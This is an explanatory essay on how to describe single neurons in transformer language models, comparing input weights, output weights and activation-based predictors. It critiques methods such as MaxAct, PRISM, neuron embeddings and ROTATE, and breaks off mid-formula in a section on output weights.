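# Input weights, output weights or learned predictors: how to choose a description of a single neuron

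## What a neuron computes and what can be used to describe it

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all such models are transformers, built from attention layers, which move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which transform each position separately. An MLP layer contains thousands of hidden units, called neurons. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, want to give each neuron a short description, such as "legal vocabulary" or "end of a list".

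A description of a neuron can come from three obvious sources. The first is its input weights, which determine when it fires. The second is its output weights, which determine what it contributes when it fires. The third is a learned predictor, a model fitted to recordings of how strongly the neuron fires on a large amount of text. These sources often yield different descriptions of the same neuron, even when each description is correct.

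### The residual stream

A transformer maintains a running vector, called the residual stream, at every token position. The vector begins as the token's embedding, a row of the embedding matrix W_E. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. At the end, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the vector into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel that layers "read" from by taking dot products with the vector and "write" to by adding to it.

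A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues therefore count about a hundred neurons per dimension that have already written to the stream by layer 25 of a 50-layer model.

The residual stream's individual coordinates also have no meaning on their own, so a researcher learns nothing from a single entry of a weight vector. Elhage and colleagues point out that, ignoring layer normalization (the rescaling step before each layer), one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behavior. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that with the normalization used in Llama-style models, one can still reorder the coordinates and flip their signs freely, but general rotations require folding the normalization's gains into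 neighboring weights.

### Plain neurons and gated neurons

In older models such as GPT-2, a neuron has one input vector w_in, a bias b and one output vector w_out. Given the (normalized) residual vector x, it computes an activation

a = f(w_in · x + b)

and adds a·w_out to the residual stream. Here f is a fixed nonlinear function, for instance ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output of the layer is just the sum of these contributions over all its neurons, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it out.

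The nonlinearity f is the reason to study single neurons. Without it, one could rotate the hidden units among themselves, undo the rotation in the output weights, and get the same layer, so no single unit would be more special than any mixture of units. Because f acts on each unit separately, the rotation can no longer be undone this way. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are more likely to be meaningful on their own, but this does not establish that they are.

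Llama, OLMo, Gemma and many other recent models use gated neurons instead. A gated neuron has two reading vectors, the gate vector w_gate and the linear input vector w_in, and (leaving out biases) its activation is a product:

a = f(w_gate · x)(w_in · x)

A gated neuron also adds a·w_out to the stream. The function f is usually Swish or GELU, smooth relatives of ReLU that dip slightly below zero for mildly negative inputs. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes how this affects the neuron's output. When w_gate · x is strongly positive, the neuron adds w_out if w_in · x is positive and subtracts it if w_in · x is negative. When w_gate · x is slightly below zero, the signs are reversed. A gated neuron can therefore push the stream in either direction along the same line, which a plain ReLU neuron can't do. In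 the 12 models the paper examines, w_gate and w_in are mostly close to perpendicular, so a gated neuron usually reads two directions.

### What the sign and length of a vector don't mean

Take a gated neuron and flip the signs of both w_in and w_out:

f(w_gate · x)(−w_in · x)(−w_out) = f(w_gate · x)(w_in · x) w_out

The two minus signs cancel, and the neuron adds exactly what it added before. Scale works the same way. Multiply w_in by any nonzero number c and divide w_out by c:

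f(w_gate · x)(c w_in · x)(w_out / c) = f(w_gate · x)(w_in · x) w_out

For example, if the gate factor is 0.5 and w_in · x is 4, the activation is 2 and the neuron adds 2w_out. If w_in were ten times longer and w_out ten times shorter, the activation would be 20, but the neuron would add the same vector, since 20 times a tenth of the original w_out is 2w_out. Sweeney proves both identities for gated MLP layers in general.

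The model behaves identically with any of these versions of the neuron. **The sign and length of w_in alone, or of w_out alone, therefore carry no meaning in a gated neuron.** For example, if w_out points toward the token *war*, an equivalent copy of the model has w_out pointing away from it. We can't tell whether the neuron promotes or suppresses *war* until we know which sign its activation takes on real text. A learned predictor has the same ambiguity, because flipping the sign of w_in also flips the sign of every recorded activation.

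One could settle the sign from the weights, for example by choosing the version in which w_in points the same way as w_gate, but this convention wouldn't reliably predict how the neuron behaves. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in OLMo-7B whose w_in and w_gate have a cosine similarity of −0.72. One would therefore expect mostly negative activations, but the neuron often activates positively.

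Length causes trouble mainly when people rank neurons. Sorting gated neurons by the length of their output weights sorts them partly by an accident of training, and so does sorting them by gradients, the derivatives of the model's error with respect to the weights. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) proves that rescaling components without changing the model's function can produce any ranking of them by gradient size, provided their gradients aren't zero, and lists gated neurons among the cases covered. Kim also tested attention heads, which have a similar symmetry. Two versions of one sentiment classifier made identical predictions, but pruning by gradient removed partly different heads from each, leaving one with 50.92% accuracy and the other with 94.84%. Kim points out that this kind of rescaling is common in practice, since compression tools routinely equalize the weight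 ranges of adjacent layers while keeping the function fixed.

Multiplying w_in by a nonzero c and dividing w_out by it preserves the cosine between them and the product of their lengths, even when c is negative and flips both vectors. The gate vector's length is also meaningful. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) notes that rescaling the gate alone changes the neuron, because doubling the input to Swish doesn't double its output. Plain neurons can be rescaled in fewer ways than gated ones. Sweeney observes that a plain ReLU neuron allows only positive rescaling (with the bias rescaled too), and that GELU neurons generally don't allow even that. The sign of a plain neuron's input weights is therefore a property of the neuron.

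### Which vector, and in which basis

Describing a neuron from its weights involves two choices that people often conflate. The first is which vector to describe: a reading vector, the output vector, or the coefficients of a fitted predictor. The second is the basis, the set of named directions used to interpret that vector. A description such as "this neuron is about courts" depends on both. If one group interprets input weights in terms of tokens and another interprets output weights in terms of learned features, a disagreement between their labels doesn't show whether it comes from the choice of vector or the choice of basis.

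Any description of a neuron needs some basis, because raw coordinates mean nothing. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about image models. It compares the problem to reverse-engineering a compiled program, where one has to name the values in the registers before the instructions make sense.

For language models, the most popular source of names is the vocabulary. **Vocabulary projection** multiplies a weight vector by W_U or W_E to get one score per token, and the researcher then looks at the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. Rotating the stream rotates these matrices too, so the scores don't depend on the arbitrary coordinates. The scores can be interpreted more directly for output weights than for input weights. Because the logits are a linear function of the final stream, a·w_out multiplied by W_U is what the neuron itself adds to each logit,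 ignoring the last normalization step and anything later layers do with the addition. For input weights, projecting w_in with W_E measures how much the neuron would respond to a token's raw embedding, while projecting it with W_U measures how much the neuron would respond to a stream already leaning toward predicting that token. Gerstner and Schütze use W_U for all three vectors. Elhage and colleagues warn that W_U shouldn't be expected to invert W_E, so the two projections of a single vector can give different word lists.

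Other neurons can serve as a basis too. The dot product of one neuron's w_out with a later neuron's w_in measures how strongly the earlier neuron's output feeds into the later one. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. They can be misleading when computed across a nonlinearity. Voss and colleagues describe image neurons that detect boundaries by responding to a change from coarse to fine texture or the reverse. Fine texture strongly influences these neurons, positively or negatively depending on where in the image it appears, but the two contributions cancel when the weights are multiplied out, so it appears to have no influence.

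Researchers can also supply named concepts by hand, such as "is Python code" or "is in capitals", but they will find only the concepts they thought to include. *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of course notes by Feucht and Bau (2024), relays a concern from research on sparse probing that a small model might have a single feature for capitals, while a larger one might have separate neurons for acronyms, Python constants and people shouting online.

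### Polysemantic neurons and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons can't be described by one name in any of these bases. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is called *polysemantic*. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

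Bricken and colleagues argue that polysemantic neurons would appear even without superposition. In their toy example, a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and there are four equally common situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts that token with certainty and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires in two unrelated situations, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, so there is no general reason for next-token training to produce neurons that each respond to one situation.

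A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is an attempt to get tidier units out of a model after training. It approximates an activation vector x as a sum of learned directions d_i, few of them active at any one time:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

An encoder (a linear map followed by ReLU) computes the strengths f_i(x), and a decoder supplies the directions d_i. The encoder's direction for a feature can differ from the decoder's. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength, and this penalty pushes most strengths to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from an MLP layer with 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features.

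The paper's features are directions in the space of the 512 neurons, not in the residual stream, so one can't directly express a neuron's w_in or w_out in terms of them. That requires an SAE trained on the residual stream, an extension the paper mentions. Such an SAE provides another basis. The researcher takes dot products between the weight vector and the feature directions, and then has to trust whatever names somebody has given the features.

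### An invented neuron

Three dimensions are enough to make the descriptions come apart. Let the axes of the residual stream stand for "business", "conflict" and "other", and take a plain ReLU neuron with

w_in = (2, 0, 0), b = −1, w_out = (0, 3, 0).

When x = (1, 0, 0), a position with one unit of "business", the activation is 2 − 1 = 1, so the neuron adds (0, 3, 0) and the stream becomes (1, 3, 0). When x = (0.5, 0, 0), the activation is zero. When x = (0, 1, 0), a position with only "conflict", the sum is −1, which ReLU turns into zero.

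This is a "business" neuron according to its input weights and a "conflict" neuron according to its output weights. Suppose that in the texts being studied, the "business" coordinate rises above one half mostly in reports of takeovers and auctions. A predictor fitted on word counts might then use "bidding", a word that appears nowhere in the neuron's weights. If an editor replaced "bidding" with "making offers" throughout, the neuron could fire as before while the predictor no longer predicted that it would.

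The choice of basis can blur even this simple picture. Give the model three tokens with the directions *war* = (0, 1, 0), *lawsuit* = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and *invoice* = (1, 0, 0). Projected onto them, w_out scores 3 for *war*, 2.4 for *lawsuit* and 0 for *invoice*. The scores of w_in are 0, 1.2 and 2. *Lawsuit* comes second on both lists, and a researcher who saw only the lists might conclude that the neuron reads and writes something related. But w_in and w_out are exactly orthogonal. The overlap comes from *lawsuit*, which leans toward both axes. (The same geometry lets a gated neuron test for one concept through two orthogonal reading vectors, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking.)

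### Four things "function" can mean

People who describe neurons usually say that they are after the neuron's function. The word covers at least four different things.

| Sense of "function" | What one examines | Answer for the invented neuron |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the neuron fire | Input weights and bias | "Business" above one half |
| What its firing changes | Output weights and the layers after them | More "conflict" |
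| What predicts its firing | Recorded activations on a body of text | The word "bidding" |
| The mapping from input to effect | All the weights together | When "business" is s > ½, adds 3(2s − 1) of "conflict" |

What makes a neuron fire is easy to confuse with what predicts its firing, because a good predictor of an event often looks like its cause. The input weights give the exact condition for firing, but it is a condition on the neuron's input x, which depends on all the earlier layers. The weights alone aren't enough to tell which texts produce an x that meets the condition. A predictor works with texts directly, but it can be accurate on the texts it was fitted to without containing anything that the neuron responds to.

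A neuron's firing can also have effects that w_out doesn't describe. In the last layer, the output weights describe nearly all of the neuron's effect. But when a neuron in an early layer writes "conflict", a later neuron may read that and write something about courtrooms. The early neuron's effect on the model's output then relates to courtrooms, which inspecting its w_out would not reveal.

The mapping from input to effect covers everything the neuron itself does, but it is the least like a description. Bricken and colleagues ask for something close to it for SAE features. They want to interpret both the conditions under which a feature is active and its downstream effects, and they want the two interpretations to be consistent. It is hard to say whether "business" and "conflict" count as consistent, and inspecting the weights will not settle the question.

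Positions on how to describe a neuron differ partly in which of these senses they use. When a neuron will fire and what would happen if it were switched off are different questions, and "business" and "conflict" are not competing answers to either. "Business" and "bidding" can compete, because both can be used to predict the neuron's activation on a new text, and on some texts one of them will be wrong.

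## The case for describing a neuron by what it reads

A neuron's activation depends on its input x only through dot products with its input weights. A plain neuron uses one, w_in · x, and a gated neuron uses two, w_gate · x and w_in · x. A Korean recipe and a Python error message will therefore produce the same activation if they give the same dot products.

A neuron's output weights don't affect when it fires. If we replaced its w_out with random numbers, the model's predictions would change, but on any fixed text the neuron would fire on the same tokens, and just as strongly, because w_out affects only later layers. The output weights are therefore at best indirect evidence of when the neuron fires.

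Recorded activations are direct evidence, but only about the recorded texts. If a neuron fires on a secret trigger phrase found in no public corpus, recordings from public text will never reveal the phrase, whereas the input weights must respond to whatever the phrase puts into the residual stream. *Weight Oracles* (2026) raises this problem for activation-based methods in general, which can't detect hidden behaviors unless the researcher already knows which inputs to try.

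This argument is hard to dispute as far as it goes. But it concerns vectors, and a description has to be in words.

### Summarizing the top activating inputs

Most descriptions of what a neuron responds to are based on its activations, not its input weights. The common shortcut, MaxAct, is to run the model on a corpus, collect the few texts on which the neuron fires most strongly, and ask a person or another language model what those texts have in common.

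A description based on the text that most activates a neuron can change with the corpus. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows this in an early language model. Its "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of BERT's final state for a special token that stands for the whole sentence. They aren't hidden units of an MLP layer, so the result applies to MLP neurons only by analogy. On questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages, the top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. On novels, they described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and pockets. A researcher who saw only one of these lists would have formed a clear but wrong idea of the neuron.

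Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons, compared with 14% of lists of ten random sentences. But they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. They also agreed on a pattern in 82% of the top-ten lists for random directions. So a clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences doesn't show that the neuron is a more meaningful unit than an arbitrary mixture of neurons.

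Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to geometry. Their corpora occupy such different regions of BERT's activation space that a linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from. The sentences farthest along a direction in one region needn't resemble those farthest along it in another. Each list still tends to look coherent because BERT places similar sentences close together. A defender of input weights would expect this, since the direction stays the same while the sample changes, but that doesn't show that anyone can interpret the direction.

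A more varied corpus helps. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and found that each set of top-activating prompts came from at least two of those datasets. The paper studies neurons that promote one particular next token, which it expects to behave more consistently than BERT's. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

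Another weakness of MaxAct is that it gives one summary to a neuron that may respond to several things. PRISM, proposed by Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), samples more widely. It takes 1,000 excerpts spread across the top 1% of a neuron's activations, groups them into five clusters with a separate sentence-embedding model, and has a language model label each cluster. Earlier work had marked one neuron in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly responding to a single concept. PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

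Kopf and colleagues scored each description by having a language model write ten texts that match it, then computing the probability that the neuron responds more strongly to one of these than to a random control text. Chance is 0.5. The best of PRISM's five descriptions averaged 0.85 for neurons in GPT-2 XL, against 0.53 for MaxAct, and 0.71 for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, against 0.54. But picking the best of five descriptions after seeing the scores would inflate any method's result. The mean over all five was 0.65 in GPT-2 XL and 0.52 in Llama, where it was no better than MaxAct. Kopf and colleagues also acknowledge that a fixed number of clusters can't guarantee that the descriptions cover everything important. *NeuronScope* (2026) is a later attempt to explain polysemantic neurons, using several cooperating language models.

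PRISM's clusters also depend on how an outside model measures sentence similarity. Two reports of football matches will probably end up in the same cluster, even if the neuron responds to a date in one and to a plural noun in the other.

### Using the input weights to sort the inputs

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, sorts activating inputs with the help of the neuron's own weights. The neuron embedding of an input is

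e = x ⊙ w_in

where ⊙ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry. Adding up the entries of e (plus the bias) gives the pre-activation, the number that goes into the function f. The neuron embedding is therefore the pre-activation before anyone has added it up, and it keeps information that the sum throws away.

For example, a neuron might have w_in = (2, 2, 0), where the axes again stand for "business", "conflict" and "other". The input (1, 0, 0) gives e = (2, 0, 0), and the input (0, 1, 0) gives e = (0, 2, 0). The entries of each embedding sum to 2, so the neuron fires equally strongly on both inputs. But the two embeddings are perpendicular, so a clustering algorithm will separate them.

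Foote applied this to every neuron in GPT-2 small, using up to 100 inputs per neuron that activated it to at least 75% of its maximum. One neuron in layer 7 split into six clusters. Another had two behaviors, one almost 50 times as common as the other, and a reader of a short list of top examples would very likely have missed the rare one. Clusters of neuron embeddings were also tighter and farther apart than clusters of the incoming vectors x, with a distance of 0.21 instead of 0.31 within clusters and 0.73 instead of 0.63 between them. That comparison measures each kind of cluster in its own space, so it doesn't establish that the tighter clusters are more meaningful.

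A deeper difficulty is that the entries of e depend on the coordinates of the residual stream, which are largely arbitrary. If we rotate the first two axes of the example by 45 degrees, the dot products don't change, so the neuron behaves exactly as before, but both inputs now have the embedding (2, 0, 0) and the two clusters become one. This weakens Foote's argument that using only quantities the model itself computes reduces the risk of imposing outside structure.

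Foote's method also needs a corpus. It clusters the inputs in that corpus, so a behavior that never appears in them gets no cluster.

### How ROTATE splits a weight vector

ROTATE (Rotation-Optimized Token Alignment in weighT spacE), a method from April 2026, finds directions inside a weight vector without running the model. It relies on a statistic called kurtosis. If a weight vector has nothing to do with particular tokens, the scores in its vocabulary projection (here with W_U) will look roughly like a bell curve. If it singles out a few tokens, most scores will be near zero and a few will be very far out. Kurtosis measures how far a set of scores z leans toward the second case:

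Kurt(z) = average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

Here μ is the mean of the scores and σ is their standard deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. If one token in a thousand scored 1 and all the others scored 0, the kurtosis would be about 995. The ROTATE paper tracked the output weights of OLMo-2-7B through training and found that their median kurtosis starts near zero and rises sharply early on, so the model learns this structure.

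The method takes a weight vector w, such as a neuron's w_gate, and searches for a nearby vector v with high kurtosis. It does this by minimizing

L = −λ log(1 + Kurt(vW_U)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term rewards kurtosis, and the rest is a penalty that grows as v turns away from w. Without the penalty, the search could settle on any direction that singles out a few tokens, even one unrelated to the neuron. The number λ sets the balance between kurtosis and the penalty.

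ROTATE doesn't adjust v directly. It learns a vector h and computes v by reflecting w in the plane perpendicular to h:

v = w(I − 2hhᵀ/‖h‖²)

This is a Householder reflection, which changes the direction of w but not its length. A single reflection can map w to any other vector of the same length, so the "rotation" is just a convenient way to search over directions. The developers also tried combining two reflections, which makes a true rotation, and got nearly identical results, as one would expect.

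Each search gives one direction, and repeating it mostly gives the same one. After each search, ROTATE therefore masks the tokens with the most extreme scores by setting those scores to zero, then starts again from the original w. It also masks "glitch tokens" from the outset, because these badly trained tokens have extreme embeddings and a search for high kurtosis would otherwise keep finding them. After 50 rounds, the neuron has 50 directions, called **vocabulary channels**. In a test on 50 neurons with four different random starting points, matching channels had an average cosine similarity of 0.9. Processing a whole layer of Gemma-2-2B-it, with 9,216 neurons, took about 3.8 hours on one GPU.

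Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of that model is a good example. It activates positively on technical text about negation, such as comparison operators in code, and negatively on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817". One w_gate channel has "negative" as its top token and another has "until", so the gate opens in both situations. Two w_in channels cover the same two subjects, and the sign of w_in · x determines the sign of the activation. On a negation example, w_in · x is +1.76 and the activation is +2.76, while on an "until" example they are −2.25 and −4.53. A description based only on the largest positive activations would miss the neuron's response to "until" phrases.

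The developers mention two other results that are less impressive than they look. The first is that the 50 channels together rebuild the original weight vector, w, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. But the penalty pushes every channel toward w, and many vectors that point partly toward w will add up to something close to it, regardless of what they mean. Fifty vectors that each had a cosine similarity of 0.5 with w, and otherwise pointed in unrelated directions, would sum to a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.97 with w.

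The second concerns each channel's top 50 tokens. The developers found that 97.1% of these tokens rank outside the top 200 in the neuron's plain vocabulary projection, and they take this as evidence that channels bring out tokens that the projection hides. However, the median rank was 122,302 in a vocabulary of 256,000, close to the median of about 128,000 expected for tokens drawn at random. The neuron's raw weights therefore give hardly any sign that it responds to a typical token on a channel's list, so the case for the channels has to come from how the neuron behaves.

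### Do the channels match the neuron's behavior?

To test that, the developers took 100 random neurons from each of four layers, two in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two in Gemma-2-2B-it. For the input side, they split only w_gate. They had a language model describe each channel, then measured two things.

*Faithfulness* measures whether inputs that fit a channel's description activate the neuron. A language model writes 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 that don't, and the channel passes if the first group activates the neuron significantly more strongly than the second.

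*Completeness* measures whether the channels cover the neuron's range. For each of 100 activating inputs, the developers find the channel most aligned with the incoming vector. They then give a language model the input, that channel's description and four descriptions from other neurons, and ask it to choose the one that explains the activation. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

For comparison, they took the 15 SAE features most aligned with each neuron's weights and described them in two ways. This table gives the better of the two SAE scores in each case.

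| Layer | Faithfulness: ROTATE | Faithfulness: SAE | Faithfulness: random | Completeness: ROTATE | Completeness: SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Llama, 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Gemma, 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gemma, 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

ROTATE scores well above the alternatives in every comparison (the SAE faithfulness scores run from 0.33 to 0.49, counting both kinds of SAE description). Its absolute results are more modest, since more than half of the channels in Gemma fail the faithfulness test. The random baseline is also surprisingly high, with between 17% and 25% of descriptions passing. At the significance level used, only about 5% should pass if the two groups of sentences activated the neuron equally on average. The groups presumably differ in ways unrelated to the description,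 which makes the test easier to pass than it seems.

ROTATE has an advantage on completeness because the comparison matches each input with the best-aligned of 50 channels, but with the best-aligned of only 15 SAE features. The inputs all come from the neuron's top 1,000 activations in a dataset of 2 million tokens, which is the top 0.05% if each input counts as one token position. A completeness of 0.55 therefore means that the descriptions explain about half of the neuron's most extreme activations, and it doesn't measure how well they explain ordinary ones.

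ROTATE needs no data to find its channels, but it does use data to describe them. The language model that writes a description sees the channel's top 50 tokens and texts from the Pile that activate the channel strongly. One of the two SAE baselines uses the same method, so the comparison with that baseline is fair, but the scores don't reflect the weights alone. If the trigger phrase from earlier were missing from the Pile, some channel might still point toward it, but its description would have to rely on the tokens.

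### What removing a channel proves

The developers also tested whether the channels cause the neuron to fire. They assigned each of a neuron's top 1,000 inputs to the channel most aligned with that input, then removed a channel from the weights w and measured how the activation changed. The activation fell toward zero on inputs assigned to the removed channel and stayed close to its original value on the others.

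Some of this has to happen. Write v for the channel scaled to length 1. Removing it from w changes w · x into

w · x − (w · v)(v · x).

The cosine penalty pushes w · v to be positive, and the test picks the channel with the largest v · x. So the amount subtracted will nearly always be positive, and when it is, the gate's input falls.

If the 50 channels add up exactly to w and overlap with it equally, the construction guarantees a fall of only 2%. The dot product w · x is then a sum of 50 terms, one per channel, and the largest term is at least as big as the average, so removing it takes away at least one fiftieth of the total. A fall to nearly zero is therefore a real finding. For most of these inputs, one channel seems to account for nearly all of the gate's response.

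It's still hard to say how much of the fall is due to the channels themselves. Choosing the best-aligned of 50 arbitrary directions for each input would also produce a noticeable fall. This selection also limits the effect on the neuron's other inputs, since by definition a different channel aligns better with them. The nonlinearity exaggerates the fall too. If removing a channel cuts the gate's input from 2 to 0.8, a 60% reduction, the Swish function's output falls from 1.76 to 0.55, a 69% reduction. Running the same procedure with 50 arbitrary directions, each as close to w as the real channels are, would separate the effect of the channels from the effect of the selection.

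A neuron's output weights need a different test because all of its output channels act at once whenever it fires. Using a technique called Patchscopes, the developers scaled up w_out several hundredfold, inserted it into the model in place of a token's representation, and gave the model a prompt that encourages it to repeat what came just before. Then they counted how many of the generated tokens were among a given channel's top 50. When they removed that channel from w_out before inserting it, its tokens' share fell by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel raised the share by 14% to 24% on average, but the standard deviation was 55 to 60 percentage points, so the effect on any particular channel could be large in either direction.

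The direction of the main result is again unsurprising, because removing the part of a vector that scores highest for certain tokens will make a model that decodes the vector produce those tokens less. The neuron also never fires during this test, so the result shows what information w_out contains but not how the neuron's firing affects the model's predictions on real text.

### Comparing whole descriptions

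Fifty channel descriptions are too many to serve as a readable description of one neuron, so the developers combined the first 25 channels of w_gate with the first 25 of w_in and had a language model condense their descriptions, once for positive activations and once for negative ones. They compared the results with two alternatives on 150 neurons from layers 12, 18 and 22 of Llama. MaxAct+VocabProj gives a language model the neuron's 20 top activating inputs and the plain vocabulary projections of w_gate and w_in. MaxAct++ generates many candidate descriptions from top activating inputs and selects the one that best lets a simulator predict the neuron's activations. Given an activating input and two descriptions, a language model chose the description that better explained the activation.

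On the neuron's top 100 inputs from the Pile, ROTATE and MaxAct+VocabProj nearly tied. ROTATE did best on inputs ranked 100 to 500, where it beat MaxAct++ in 63% to 69% of comparisons. These percentages have some sampling error because the comparisons covered 50 neurons per layer. ROTATE also clearly beat MaxAct+VocabProj on those inputs and on inputs from FineWeb, a different corpus.

The argument for input weights predicts this pattern. A description built from a neuron's most extreme inputs should fit those inputs well and get worse on weaker ones or on a new corpus. The input weights aren't specific to any range of activations. However, the evidence covers only activations near the peak. The developers call ranks 100 to 500 "moderate", but in a corpus of 2 million tokens, rank 500 is still within the top 0.025%.

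The judging rules may also have helped ROTATE. Under these rules, the language model should let a description win if at least one of its themes explains the example, and should not penalize it for covering other themes. This favors descriptions that list many themes, and one that named everything would do very well despite being useless. ROTATE's description of neuron 496 in layer 12 mentions the word "the", workplace interactions, code overrides, philosophical concepts, login authentication, cardinal directions and possibly female names. It beat the rival description on a passage about a cruise to the Panama Canal in which the highlighted word was "the". Nobody checked whether the neuron stays inactive on texts about workplaces or logins.

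MaxAct, one of the rivals, was also weaker than it could have been. In preliminary trials on negative activations, a version with no vocabulary projection won 61.8% of its comparisons, while the version the developers used won 47.1%. They chose that version because it included more kinds of evidence.

All these comparisons concern which inputs activate the neuron. The final descriptions use no output weights, and the developers didn't test whether the descriptions contain any information about the neuron's effect on the model's output. ROTATE's wins therefore can't show that its descriptions are better accounts of the neuron as a whole, though this limitation doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know when a neuron fires.

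### Are vocabulary tokens a valid basis?

The main objection to describing neurons by their input weights is that a raw weight vector can't be interpreted without a basis, and nobody has shown that any particular basis is the right one. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), which studies models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, treats an interpretable basis for the weights of ordinary, dense models as still unidentified. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), which interprets the weights of the image-and-text model CLIP, argues that earlier work on language models missed much of the meaning by projecting weights onto tokens and listing the nearest ones.

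ROTATE's appendix supports the objection in its simplest form. The most obvious way to read a weight vector is to take the top 50 tokens of its plain vocabulary projection, mask them, take the next 50, and so on. The appendix tests this method as a baseline called TopK-Iter. On 20 neurons from Gemma, it scored 0.10 on faithfulness and 4% on completeness, when guessing would have given 20%. A score that far below chance means that the judge usually found another neuron's description more convincing. FastICA, a standard algorithm that, like ROTATE, looks for high kurtosis, did about as well as chance, with 0.25 and 18%. So any success ROTATE has comes from its particular way of searching, and doesn't justify reading tokens straight off a neuron's input weights.

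Vocabulary tokens also suit some layers better than others. ROTATE always uses W_U. Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so W_U is a reasonable choice for its early layers too. Llama has two separate matrices, and its early layers read a stream that is still close to the token embeddings. The main ROTATE experiments use layers 18 and 22 because the stream there is better aligned with W_U.

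An appendix gives results for more layers. Llama's layers 4 and 8 both scored about 0.50 on faithfulness, down from 0.71 in layer 18, and 0.41 and 0.36 on completeness, down from 0.55. These scores are clearly lower but still well above chance. Gemma doesn't follow the same pattern. Its faithfulness was 0.47 in layer 2 and 0.46 in layer 18, and its worst scores on both measures came from layer 24, even though the vocabulary might be expected to fit best near the end of the model.

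Learned features are the main alternative basis. *Circuit Insights* (2025) interprets these features, not neurons, by their weight connections to earlier features and to tokens, assuming that the strongest connections matter in every context. In one case study, it compares these connections with those active on the prompt "The team completed all". Two strong connections appeared in both sets, but the prompt also produced connections that depended on the preceding words. One prompt is weak evidence for an assumption about all contexts. Researchers also usually name learned features from their top activating inputs, so this basis again depends on a corpus.

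The ROTATE paper replies that the method deliberately looks only for directions aligned with the vocabulary, and that the completeness scores show these directions account for a substantial part of what neurons do. It accepts that ROTATE can't describe functions that have little to do with particular tokens, such as regulating the model's confidence or tracking position in the text. The reply is fair for the strongest activations, where the channels explain roughly half of the inputs in the chosen layers, but it doesn't explain the other half. Some of those inputs may match channels that the language model described badly, and better descriptions would recover them. Others may activate the neuron through directions that no list of tokens could describe. In those cases, the input weights would still determine exactly when the neuron fires, but they wouldn't give us a way to put it into words.

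## The case for describing a neuron by what it writes

A neuron affects the model only by adding a·w_out to the residual stream, and its input weights contain no information about the direction of that vector. If we set its output weights to zero, any correct description of what it reads would stay correct, but the rest of the model would run as if the neuron didn't exist.

What a neuron writes matters most to people who want to change how a model behaves. Steering sets the neuron's activation directly, overriding the input weights, so what the neuron normally responds to doesn't affect the result. Anyone who wants to delete a neuron needs to know what the model will lose. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, argue that good descriptions for steering should therefore focus on outputs. They also cite earlier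 work in which neurons lacked causal influence on the concepts named in their input-based descriptions.

The activation still matters, though. The output weights determine the line along which a neuron moves the residual stream, and the activation determines how far and, in a gated neuron, in which direction. Deleting a neuron changes nothing on texts where its activation is zero, so predicting which texts a deletion will affect requires knowing when the neuron fires.

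### Output weights as promoted tokens

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, proposed treating each neuron's output as an update to the model's prediction. Let x be the stream before the neuron's contribution and e_t the unembedding vector of token t. If we turn the stream directly into a prediction, the neuron changes it like this:

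P(t) ∝ exp(e_t · x) · exp(a e_t · w_out)

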